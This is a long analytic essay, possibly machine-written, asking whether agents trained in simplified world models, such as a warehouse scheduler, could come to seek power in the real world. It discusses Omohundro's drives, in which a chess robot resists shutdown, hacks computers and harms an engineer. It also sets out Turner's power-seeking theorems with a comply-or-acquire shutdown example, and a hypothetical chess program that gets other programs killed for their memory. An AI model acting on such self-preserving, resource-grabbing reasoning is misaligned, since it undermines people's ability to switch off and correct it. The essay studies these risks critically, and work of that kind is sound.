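# Can Agents Trained in Simplified World Models Gain Real-World Influence?

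## What a simplified world model leaves out

Artificial agents are programs that choose one action after another to score well on some measure. Engineers often train them, or have them plan, in a simplified model, an environment with fewer states, actions or effects than the part of the world it represents. Some AI safety researchers expect highly capable agents to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goal. An agent cannot plan to acquire something for which its model has no variable. But this may not remove the danger, because the agent's outputs may still control real machines and direct real people, and the agent may have learned habits or facts that apply outside the model. The question is whether such an agent could learn to seek power at all, and whether that tendency, or its effects, could carry over into the real world.

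Warehouse schedulers are a convenient example because companies build them. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, trained one for Dematic, a maker of warehouse equipment. Their program, the "manager", divides a warehouse into zones and assigns one to each worker, meaning each human picker and each vehicle that carries the picked items. Other software then chooses the shelf and the route. The smallest warehouse of this type had four zones, four pickers and eight vehicles. In the large one, the best version of the system picked about 1,371 order lines an hour (a line is one item and its quantity), against 1,230 for the better of two rules used in industry. All the training and testing took place in simulators. Suppose a company installs the version for the smallest warehouse in a real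 building, and real pickers and vehicles go where it sends them.

### The scheduler as a decision process

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Krnjaic and colleagues use a related model with several agents that each observe only part of the state, but the simpler MDP is enough here.

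A state describes everything the model represents about the situation. For the scheduler, this is where each worker is, where each is heading and which orders the vehicles carry. The action set contains every output the agent can choose. With four zones and twelve workers, there are 4¹², or almost 17 million, combined assignments, and none of them is a purchase, a message or a change to the scheduler's own software. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

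A picker gets a reward of 0.1 for each item it places on a vehicle. A vehicle gets 0.1 for receiving the item and another 0.1 for delivering the finished order. Every worker loses 0.01 per time step, and the manager's reward is the sum of the rewards of the workers it has assigned a zone. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. Krnjaic and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward a thousand steps away counts for almost nothing.

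A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the average discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, that the agent earns by following the policy from that state. Training searches for a policy with high value.

Someone has to decide how to represent a real warehouse to an agent, for example as a list of locations and orders. This encoding, called a state representation, determines which situations the agent can tell apart. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that every MDP relies on such an encoding, usually implicitly, because nobody has access to the raw states of the world.

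### Training environment, carried model and world

The environment in which the scheduler trained, the world model it carries or plans with, and the building where its assignments take effect are three different things. The training environment is usually a simulator because, as *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (2019) explains, training in a real warehouse is unsafe and experience there accumulates slowly. A world model is a representation that predicts what follows from each action. People can write it by hand, or the agent can learn it.

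The carried model can also come from real-world data. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes a family of predictive models trained on the movement records of robots in working warehouses. The version that scored best on most measures used about five million robot-hours of data, and its makers tested it on predictions sixty seconds ahead. Yet the encoding describes each robot only by position, heading, goal and load, and the floor by the location and purpose of each spot. It has no entry for the people at the workstations. Training on real-world data does not by itself give a model more variables. A carried model can also be richer than the training environment, as when engineers use a language model already trained on a great deal of text about real warehouses to run a toy one.

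Agents also differ in how they get a policy. A learned policy comes from many trials, during which training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until actions that earn reward become likely. The trained network then maps states to actions without using the simulator again. A planned policy comes from search, in which a program uses a model to predict the result of each candidate action and takes the best one. Some systems combine learning and planning. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide which robots have right of way. A planner then computes paths one robot at a time, routing each robot around those ranked above it. In simulation, this moved 25 per cent more goods on average than the same planner with random rankings, though Robohub's *AI system learns to keep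 warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the system as still far from real-world deployment.

Planners and learned policies go wrong in different ways. A planner chooses actions using its model, so a consequence missing from the model cannot count for or against any action until someone changes the model. *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024) found that plans made without regard to congestion had 17 to 28 per cent lower throughput than congestion-aware plans in a more realistic model that included congestion. What a model omits is a weaker guide to how a learned policy will behave. The network keeps whatever habits earned reward, and these can persist in places where the reason for them no longer applies. If training continues on results from the real building, even consequences that the model has no variable for can shape the network, because they affect the score.

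### Power within a model and influence outside it

Power in this debate means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with money, which helps with many aims, and physical restraint, which hinders most of them. The paper also defines a formal measure, POWER, which is roughly an agent's best prospects averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent seeks power when it chooses actions because they widen the range of outcomes it can later bring about. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help achieve many different final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this claim in 2012.

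An agent can seek power that exists only inside a simulated world. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most possible reward functions in the game, a policy that maximizes long-run average reward avoids immediate death. Their proof covers optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they leave learned policies in the real world to later work. The scheduler might do something similar by keeping one vehicle idle in the middle of the floor, where it can serve any zone at short notice.

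Influencing the real world requires much less of an agent than seeking power in it. Suppose the warehouse scheduler keeps sending pickers to the coldest aisle and half of them resign. Its assignments caused the resignations, but it would have made the same assignments had everyone stayed, because resignations played no part in its choices. To seek power in the world, the scheduler would have to choose some assignments because they, for example, made it harder for the company to switch it off. Evidence that it has a large effect, or that an agent seeks power in a maze, does not establish that the scheduler chooses assignments for such reasons.

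### The ways a model simplifies

Most visibly, a simplified world model leaves out actions. The scheduler cannot order another vehicle because none of its outputs represents that action. Designers also remove actions to make learning easier. Krnjaic and colleagues, for example, restrict where pickers may go, and note the drawback that a picker can no longer walk ahead and wait for a vehicle. An agent cannot select a missing action unless someone adds it to the action set. But even a small set of outputs can have many effects. "Send picker 3 to zone 2" is a single output in the model, but carrying it out in the building may also block an exit or leave a new employee working alone. Such consequences, which the model has no variables for, are called unmodelled effects.

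Models also merge states. A representation is coarse when it gives many real situations the same code, and Vereecken and colleagues use a five-state example to show the problem this can cause. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b. Action *a* then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. If a model merges 2a and 2b, the probability that *a* leads from the merged state to state 3 depends on the agent's previous action. It is one after *a* and zero after *b*, so no single number is correct and the Markov property fails. A modeller can restore an MDP by averaging over the merged states with some choice of weights, but this makes the model less accurate.

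In the warehouse, 2a might be a fresh picker and 2b a picker whom the scheduler's earlier assignments have exhausted. If the encoding records only the picker's location, the two look identical. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states formally that a policy defined on merged states must behave the same way in every situation that shares a code. The exhausted picker's slower work then appears in the data as unexplained delay.

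A policy with memory can respond to some of what its state representation leaves out. A scheduler that kept a record of past inputs could learn that picking slows after six distant assignments in a row, even with no variable for tiredness. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, explain that an outside observer can distinguish states of the world that look the same to the agent. But the agent can tell more states apart over time than from a single sensor reading, because its actions change what the sensors register next. In a warehouse example from *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022), a robot receives its own position in a five-by-five region and twelve yes-or-no entries for items awaiting collection. It receives nothing about the neighbouring robots that take items from the same shelves, but an item that vanishes while the robot is elsewhere suggests that a neighbour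 took it.

Simplified world models often leave out people and hardware entirely. In the second simulator that Krnjaic and colleagues used, vehicles bring shelves to a person at a picking station who is "not modelled". The objective also omits travel distance and energy use. They connect these with maintenance costs and staff welfare, and hope to add them later. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) finds that studies of spaces shared by humans and robots rarely consider human factors. For *It Takes Two to Tango*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that includes breakdowns, vehicles of different sizes and a protected corridor for repair workers. One path-finding method, DHC, succeeded in every run with identical vehicles and in 72.9 per cent of runs with mixed ones. These results compare one simulator with another, and they measure competence.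 They suggest that omissions often make an agent worse at its job, which is a reason to expect accidents from it before anything like strategic behaviour.

The scheduler's model has no off switch, an omission that bears directly on power-seeking. Turner and colleagues' argument that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown relies on a state that represents being shut down. If the model has no such state, a policy chosen within it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown.

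Finally, episodes are short. The simulator with human pickers resets after 80 orders. The policy handles about 800,000 orders over 10,000 training episodes, but no reward depends on how an assignment affects orders beyond the 80th in its episode. An assignment that loses an hour today but saves a day next week therefore lowers the reward, so this kind of training does little to encourage gathering resources over time. The real building does not reset, so the policy's effects can outlast an episode. A floor worn down by vehicles stays worn, and the next shift uses the same policy.

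### Four questions for the evidence

Evidence about agents of this kind has to answer four separate questions.

1. Do the agent's outputs have unmodelled effects? For a scheduler that directs real workers the answer is almost certainly yes, and what remains open is how large the effects are and whether they accumulate.
2. Does real feedback, meaning information about real consequences, reach the process that selects the policy? It does if the company retrains the scheduler every month on actual pick rates, or merely keeps whichever version did best. It does not if the company trains the network once in a simulator and then freezes it.
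3. Does the agent know of a world beyond the model? The scheduler's inputs are locations and orders, with no hint of a company or a power supply. An agent built on a language model may bring such knowledge with it.
4. Does what the agent learned to pursue apply in that world? A habit of parking a vehicle in the middle of the floor means something only where there are vehicles. A tendency to keep options open could apply almost anywhere.

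Effects that the model leaves out can give an agent real-world influence, but they do not by themselves make it seek power. It seeks power in the world only if its choices also depend on how they affect its position there, which could come about in two ways. Real-world feedback could create this dependence without the agent representing it. For example, if monthly retraining happened to favour schedulers that were awkward to switch off, such schedulers would persist even though none of them had a variable for the switch. Alternatively, an agent that knows about the real world could pursue there what it learned to pursue inside the model.

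## The philosophical dispute over the chess machine

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, opens *The Basic AI Drives* with the best-known argument that even an agent with a narrow goal would seek power. He claims that, unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of who gets hurt. He thinks these behaviours follow from simply having a goal, so nobody has to program them. If the argument works for chess, it should also work for a warehouse scheduler, whose goal is about as narrow. Critics reply that a chess program's goal concerns only the board, so it gives the program no reason to act anywhere else.

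### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro explained the steps in a short talk in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. To him, it doesn't matter what the goal is, or whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover.

Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better search algorithm would improve its play in every later game, so its chess goal gives it a reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter that goal. The system therefore has reason to study how it works and to write its goal out explicitly as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

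It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, using time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Omohundro infers that a self-improving system will move towards behaving this way.

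Omohundro argues that the robot will protect its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. It will protect itself, because it can't win games when it is off. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. Such a robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would also kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and accepts that designers can counteract them by giving the system other values.

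To illustrate the self-protection step, suppose the robot wins ten games a day and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. If it plays all day, it will finish with ten wins. If it spends half the day barricading the socket, it will win five games today and ten on each day that follows, for a total of fifteen by tomorrow evening. Building the barricade is therefore the better choice if the goal is to win as many games as possible.

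This calculation requires a goal that counts future games. The robot must also represent itself as a machine with a plug and have some action that affects the socket. An ordinary chess program has none of these. It compares the legal moves in one position by how likely each is to win the current game. None of those moves affects the socket, future games do not count toward the score, and no position on the board represents the program being off.

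Omohundro's definition of intelligence builds the world into his argument, and an example in his talk shows how much depends on how designers formulate a goal. A chess robot might keep an internal counter of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what the designers want to happen in the world. This removes the incentive to fake wins, but it also makes sockets relevant to the robot's goal. He does not discuss a goal that refers only to positions in the current game, which is closer to what chess programs have.

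Omohundro's later versions are more conditional. In *The Future of Computing* (2012), posted on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, the robot is motivated to break into other computers if it learns that the internet exists and that connected machines could help it play. It tries to improve its algorithms if it can access its source code, and it looks for money once it has discovered what money buys. Omohundro doubts that simple prohibitions would help much after that. For example, a robot with a built-in revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine might rob customers from just outside that distance. But he attaches no such condition to the robot's resistance to being unplugged, and writes as if it already understood what unplugging means.

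Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the self-protection drive to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then you should try to stay on. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which systems meet the condition. Omohundro applies it to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. He also lists objections he has met, for example that the argument anthropomorphizes machines or holds only for evolved systems. He does not list the objection that the system's goal may not extend to the world in which someone turns it off.

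Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguish a weak reading of Omohundro from a strong one. The weak reading is that an AI of no special design *could* develop these drives. They think this is almost certainly true, because every step makes the AI better at achieving its goal and is therefore consistent with its original programming. The strong reading is that such an AI very probably *would* develop them, which requires further assumptions. Many humans turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational, so intelligent agents do not always have these drives. An agent might also decide that becoming a strict utility maximizer is too risky, since it could permanently lose values it had failed to write into its utility function. And inconsistent preferences do little harm if others rarely exploit them.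 Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Omohundro's argument is still useful as a model of simplified agents, much as supply and demand curves are a model of simplified people. Designers can then explain how their own system departs from it.

A chess program departs from it before any of these assumptions matter. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a superintelligent chess computer whose programmers wanted it only to perform well at chess, and they accept that it could seek resources. Whether it could depends on what "perform well" covers, which their list of hidden assumptions omits.

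### Goals that stop at the edge of the board

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, published in 2018 by Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a research project at Utrecht University, raises an objection on this point. The paper first questions whether programs have goals at all, since people define both the algorithm and the space of possibilities it searches, but it grants for the sake of argument that it can be useful to talk as if they did. Even so, a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to its search space, which consists of the positions that legal moves can reach. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of its chance of winning from position s. V is undefined for the situation "the owner is reaching for the plug", because that situation is not a chess position. More computing power would make V more accurate, but it would not extend V to sockets and owners.

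The author says it begs the question to reply that a program's search space might include tactics from outside the game, arguing that someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. This is a large concession today, because an agent built on a language model can play chess and also run commands on the computer where the game is taking place. The objection therefore works well for a planner with a closed list of moves, but offers no reassurance about agents that can write code or send messages.

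It is also less secure for learned policies, because nobody writes out a trained network's goal. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, adapts the objection to them. After training, a chess network receives no reward for winning. It does not treat the boards it sees as parts of the same game, and it never seeks more opponents. "Trying to win" describes its moves well, but so do other descriptions. "Win this game", "win as many games as possible" and "choose moves like those that won in training" can all fit the same move on the board, though they imply very different behaviour outside the game. Training on legal positions never includes a case where these descriptions disagree, so it cannot select the one that would be dangerous in the world. The post adds that neurons used for real-world context would be wasted, since they could be used for chess.

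An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check whether any was dangerous. The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that enough optimization would make a chess program dangerous. That is a considerable retreat from Omohundro's talk, which applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all the others presented at the conference. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model can write any sentence, but training it to play chess well would not, in this author's view, give it a general desire to win.

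Both explanations fit chess, but they lead to different conclusions about the warehouse scheduler. Checking a list of outputs works only if each output is safe wherever and whenever it takes effect. That is usually true of a chess move on a screen, but it may not be true of a zone assignment, which can have unmodelled effects. Nobody can therefore certify the scheduler as safe by reading through its possible assignments. The point about narrow training still applies to the scheduler, and suggests that any harm it caused would be accidental.

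### Whether narrow desires can become broad

Jebari and Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a narrow goal could not broaden by itself as a system became more intelligent. They use a standard philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs, which represent the world, and desires, which set what to achieve in it. They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Desire in this sense involves no feeling, so even a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading.

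They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. They contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, which has the relatively unproductive desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It has no desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

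The argument depends on how agents acquire desires. Looking out of the window can correct a belief about whether it is raining, but it cannot by itself make anyone want rain. A new desire must therefore come either from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Jebari and Lundborg add that an agent cannot derive a desire more productive than the ones it started with. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3 from its desire for a winning position. It cannot derive the desire to win from the desire to move the pawn, or a desire to make paper clips from either. A specialized agent will therefore stay specialized, however intelligent it becomes, unless something outside it intervenes.

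Jebari and Lundborg separately consider the case where researchers build an agent with a broad desire and mistake it for a specialized agent because it is not yet very intelligent. Their imaginary Iron Ore AI wants to produce pig iron, and after some improvement it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they do not argue the point in full.

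Jebari and Lundborg's reasoning is persuasive when people specify a goal and the agent works out what follows from it, but much less so when the goal is learned. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of chess and a score for the result, and training adjusted the network until its moves won games. Nobody wrote a desire about chess pieces into the network. Under Jebari and Lundborg's classification, training is an outside influence, like natural selection, which they call a kind of "programmer". Natural selection produced animals with broad desires from ancestors without them, so the rule that narrow desires cannot generate broad ones does not limit what training can put into a network. They respond that evolutionary methods are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them towards particular traits. But researchers who train a network usually choose the score, and more than one internal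 tendency can earn the same score.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer steers a character through a maze and earns reward for saving sheep, while a wolf can kill the character. He thinks the computer acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has merely learned which sequence of moves gets the best score, and would not avoid other predators. Whether they are right depends on the training. A network trained in only one maze could succeed by memorizing the sequence. If it trained in ten thousand mazes, with wolves in some and bears or pits in others, it would do better with a general habit of avoiding whatever ends the episode. Jebari and Lundborg hold that we can appropriately attribute a desire to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By that standard, a network with the general habit does desire to survive in mazes, and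 experiments would have to establish how far that desire extends beyond them.

They also consider whether desires about the real world might broaden even though desires about a model cannot. For example, a robotic lawnmower that kept getting stuck on sticks might come to want to get rid of the tree they fall from. They reply with the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It follows rules, such as turning in a new direction after it bumps into something, that make it appear to want a clean room, and working in real rooms has not given it a wider aim. By the same reasoning, moving the warehouse scheduler from its simulator into a building would not broaden what it pursues. Retraining it on results from the building could, because the change would then come from outside the agent.

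### The computer that runs the search

The Utrecht objection and the argument about productive desires both treat a chess program as an abstract procedure, but in practice it runs on a computer with limited memory, alongside other programs. In an online discussion of goal-directed AI, one participant remarked that superhuman chess and Go programs had never tried to kill other programs on the same computer to free up resources. In response, another worked out how a program like AlphaZero might learn to do so, even though none of its outputs refers to other programs.

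AlphaZero looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, and its network influences whether the search considers more alternatives or follows a few lines deeper. A bigger tree takes up more memory. Suppose the programmers forgot to set a limit. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close programs to recover some, and it does not always close the one responsible. If it closes the others, the chess program can use their memory to examine more of the tree, evaluate positions more accurately and win more often. Training strengthens whatever tends to precede a win, so over many games it could strengthen a habit of searching widely at the start, until the operating system closes the competing programs, and then searching more thoroughly. The network would still have no variable for memory and no concept of another program.

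This case is hypothetical and needs several things to go wrong together. The participant who proposed it also conceded that AlphaZero's own network might be unable to detect the benefit, which could look like random noise in its estimates. Variants in which the network controls the search directly would be more likely to detect it. But the general mechanism has precedents. The same participant cited an evolved tic-tac-toe program that made the board so large that its opponents crashed, and evolved electronic circuits have relied on physical effects their designers never intended to use.

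The Utrecht author's claim that a chess program cannot step outside its search space "by definition" therefore holds for what the program can consider, but not for what training can select. So even training entirely in a simulator can involve a little real feedback, through the memory and speed of the computer running it. The resulting habit would be fragile, though, because it would achieve nothing on a computer with a memory limit, and a policy with no representation of memory could not look for another way to get more.

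A sceptic in the discussion saw the example as a case of what programmers call a leaky abstraction, in which details that are supposed to be hidden, here memory, affect the result anyway. The example depends on how a particular operating system handles a memory shortage. The sceptic argued that no theorem about goal-directed agents would have led a programmer to think of the problem, and that a programmer who did think of it could prevent it by capping memory use, without needing a theorem. Someone else pointed out that the case for considering such programs safe also depends on leaky abstractions. That seems right, and it matters more for the scheduler than for chess, because "it only assigns zones" is an abstraction that hides the pickers' health as well as the computer's memory.

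### Agents inside and outside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe two characters who help clarify the disagreement. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of parts. She is too small to model all of it in detail, there is no clear boundary for her inputs and outputs to cross, and she can alter herself.

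Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and observe that the leading theories of rational choice mostly describe agents of this type. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment a computer could simulate and chooses actions with high expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. An ordinary MDP also places the agent outside the environment. The transition probabilities in the warehouse scheduler's MDP describe pickers and vehicles, and the scheduler appears only as the source of the assignments.

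Omohundro's robot reasons like Emmy. It knows that it is a machine in a room, that it could rewrite its own algorithm, and that someone might unplug it. A real chess program reasons like Alexei but is in Emmy's situation, since it runs on hardware that people can modify or switch off. Omohundro's critics are right that the program's way of reasoning limits what it can plan. But the memory example depends on the program's situation, which determines how its search affects the computer and what training can reward.

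Two of Demski and Garrabrant's open problems are relevant to whether an agent could move from Alexei's way of reasoning to Emmy's. The first arises in searches through very large spaces of possible programs. If some of those programs are themselves agents, the search may find one whose aims differ from those of the people running it. Jebari and Lundborg's argument leaves this possibility open. The second problem is what an agent should do when it discovers that the concepts in its goal do not match the world. A chess agent would face this problem as soon as it learned about the rest of the world, because a goal defined on board positions does not specify whether to count a game on another computer or a win against a bribed opponent.

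Alex Turner, who also led the work on theorems about power-seeking in MDPs, has a thought experiment in which an AI is fully aware of people but has no reason to seek power over them. People live in the left half of a universe and the AI operates in the right half. They give it a utility function, after which neither half can affect the other. Total utility is the sum of the utilities of the two halves, U = U_left + U_right. The AI's actions change only U_right, so U_left is a constant. An AI that judges its actions by what they cause gains nothing from harming or controlling people, however intelligent it is and however little its goal has to do with human welfare. Turner notes that an AI with a different decision theory might behave differently. The AI could still gather all the resources in its own half, and people would still find it hard to specify a goal that made that half go well.

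Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the agent's environment, not only on a badly chosen goal. An agent whose model has no variable for people is like the agent in Turner's divided universe, because it cannot see any advantage in controlling them. But in Turner's universe the division also protects the people, because no effect can cross it. Leaving the pickers' health out of the scheduler's model does not protect them, because the scheduler's assignments still decide where they walk all day.

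## Theorems on power within a model

Turner's divided universe suggests that an agent's reasons to seek power depend on the structure of its environment, and Turner and colleagues proved theorems about this dependence. They fix the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, let the reward function vary, and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. A simplified world model can itself be an MDP, so the theorems can apply to an agent that plans in one. But whoever builds the model decides which states and actions it contains, and small changes to these can reverse the result.

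### The formula for POWER

The formula starts from V*(s, γ), the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s with reward function R and discount factor γ. If this number is high, the agent is well placed to pursue R. To measure how well placed it is to pursue goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

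E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change the reward for being there. The difference can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step. For example, if the agent can get a reward of 0.7 at every later step, the bracket equals 0.7γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 0.7.

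Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n such states, the average is n/(n + 1). A state adds less POWER if the agent cannot stay there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a second state that it must leave at once. Its POWER is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1, because it can collect the second reward only every other step.

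By their definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads on average to states with higher POWER. The definition ignores why the agent chose the action, so an action can meet it even if the agent isn't seeking power in the ordinary sense.

POWER also depends on D. If the only reward function in D rewards being switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. A general claim about power-seeking has to hold across many distributions, and the main theorems are about what is true of most of them.

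### Why more options usually win

Suppose an agent must go left or right, and can reach the states on each side only by going that way. Going left opens up some futures. Going right opens up a copy of those futures, with the same arrangement but different states, plus at least one other worthwhile future.

If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right produces a reward function that makes right strictly better. Every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards between states. The side with more options cannot lose this vote, which is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour it. A similar argument shows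 that going right usually leads to higher POWER.

Exact copies are hard to find in practice. When an agent discounts later rewards, a future that takes two steps to reach is not a copy of one that takes one step. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states these agents end up in matter, so one set of final states only has to contain a copy of the other. This version supports the claim about shutdown, since being off is usually one final state among many.

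The proofs assume a finite MDP, an optimal policy, and an agent that can observe the full state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalize but have not proved this.

It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going north gives access to three final states and a POWER of 3/4, while going north-east gives access to only two of those states and a POWER of 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour unless the third state has the highest reward.

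### A robot, a key and nine rooms

Suppose a robot at the end of its shift can choose "comply" or "acquire". If it chooses "comply", it goes to a charging bay, where someone switches it off permanently. If it chooses "acquire", it picks up a master key and enters a corridor with nine rooms. It must enter one, and the door then locks behind it permanently. The model has ten final states, each with an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

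POWER is 1/2 in the bay and 9/10 in the corridor. When γ is close to 1, the one step spent in the corridor hardly matters, so "acquire" is optimal whenever the best room has a higher reward than the bay. Each of the ten final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "acquire" is optimal for nine-tenths of reward functions. This fraction doesn't depend on the even spread of rewards, because randomly shuffling any ten different rewards among the final states puts the highest in the bay one time in ten.

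This result depends on the robot giving weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of γ, "acquire" is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.4γ. That is about 0.90 at the warehouse scheduler's γ of 0.99, but 0.7 at a γ of 0.5. At γ = 0 it is 0.5, because the robot then compares the bay with the corridor and ignores the rooms.

Changing the model changes these numbers, even if the building stays the same:

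| Model | POWER after "comply" | POWER after "acquire" | Share of reward functions that make "acquire" optimal (γ near 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bay, nine separate rooms | 1/2 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| One bay, nine rooms merged into one state | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One bay, no "acquire" action | 1/2 | none | no choice to make |
| 99 separate bays, nine separate rooms | 99/100 | 9/10 | 9/108 |

In the second model, the robot's map records only that it is "in a room". The corridor leads to one final state with one reward, so the key no longer offers extra options. In the third model, the robot has no output for picking up the key, so no reward function can make it pick up the key, and the question of whether to comply does not arise.

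The last model has a charging area with 99 numbered bays, and the map records which one the robot is in. There are 108 final states, and for 99/108 of reward functions, or about 92 per cent, the best one is a bay. The robot ends up switched off in every bay, so having more bays gives it no power in the ordinary sense. But the theorem treats each distinct state in the model as an option, and by that count complying leaves the robot more options.

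Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win a lottery just because some policy would have you choose the winning ticket, so they replace the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows of. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five final states, but reaching either of two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With random rewards, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Similarly, if a robot stands beside a key that its model omits, an observer can see what the robot could do with the key, but the key gives the robot no additional POWER in the sense relevant to its own choices.

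### Outcomes the robot cannot tell apart

Merging the rooms gives the robot less reason to take the key, but it also prevents a designer from penalizing one room alone. Suppose that in one of the nine rooms the robot would block the only fire exit. If the rooms are separate, a designer can give that room a low reward, and an optimal robot will avoid it. Merging gives all nine rooms a single reward, so no reward function can make the robot avoid that room while still letting it enter the others.

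With random rewards and separate rooms, the robot blocks the exit for one reward function in ten. With merged rooms, it enters one of them for half of all reward functions, and something outside the model determines which. If every door is equally likely, it blocks the exit in 1/18 of cases. But if its motors always carry it through the nearest door, and that door leads to the fire exit, it blocks the exit in half of cases. Merging the rooms can therefore make blocking the exit five times as common, even though the robot has no reason to seek that outcome.

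The merged model makes the robot indifferent between the rooms, but not averse to the harmful one. Similarly, a scheduler whose state representation merges fresh pickers with exhausted ones has no reason to exhaust them or to stop if it is doing so.

### Whether the choice of model is arbitrary

The 99 bays illustrate an objection that several people put to Turner. They argued that if the result depends on how finely someone divides up the states, it reflects the modeller's choices and reveals little about the agent. One shutdown state in a diagram might "really" be a million states that look the same to us, and then most reward functions would favour shutdown. One critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog's contents, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so the diagram of possible futures becomes an endlessly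 branching tree in which every position has the same POWER.

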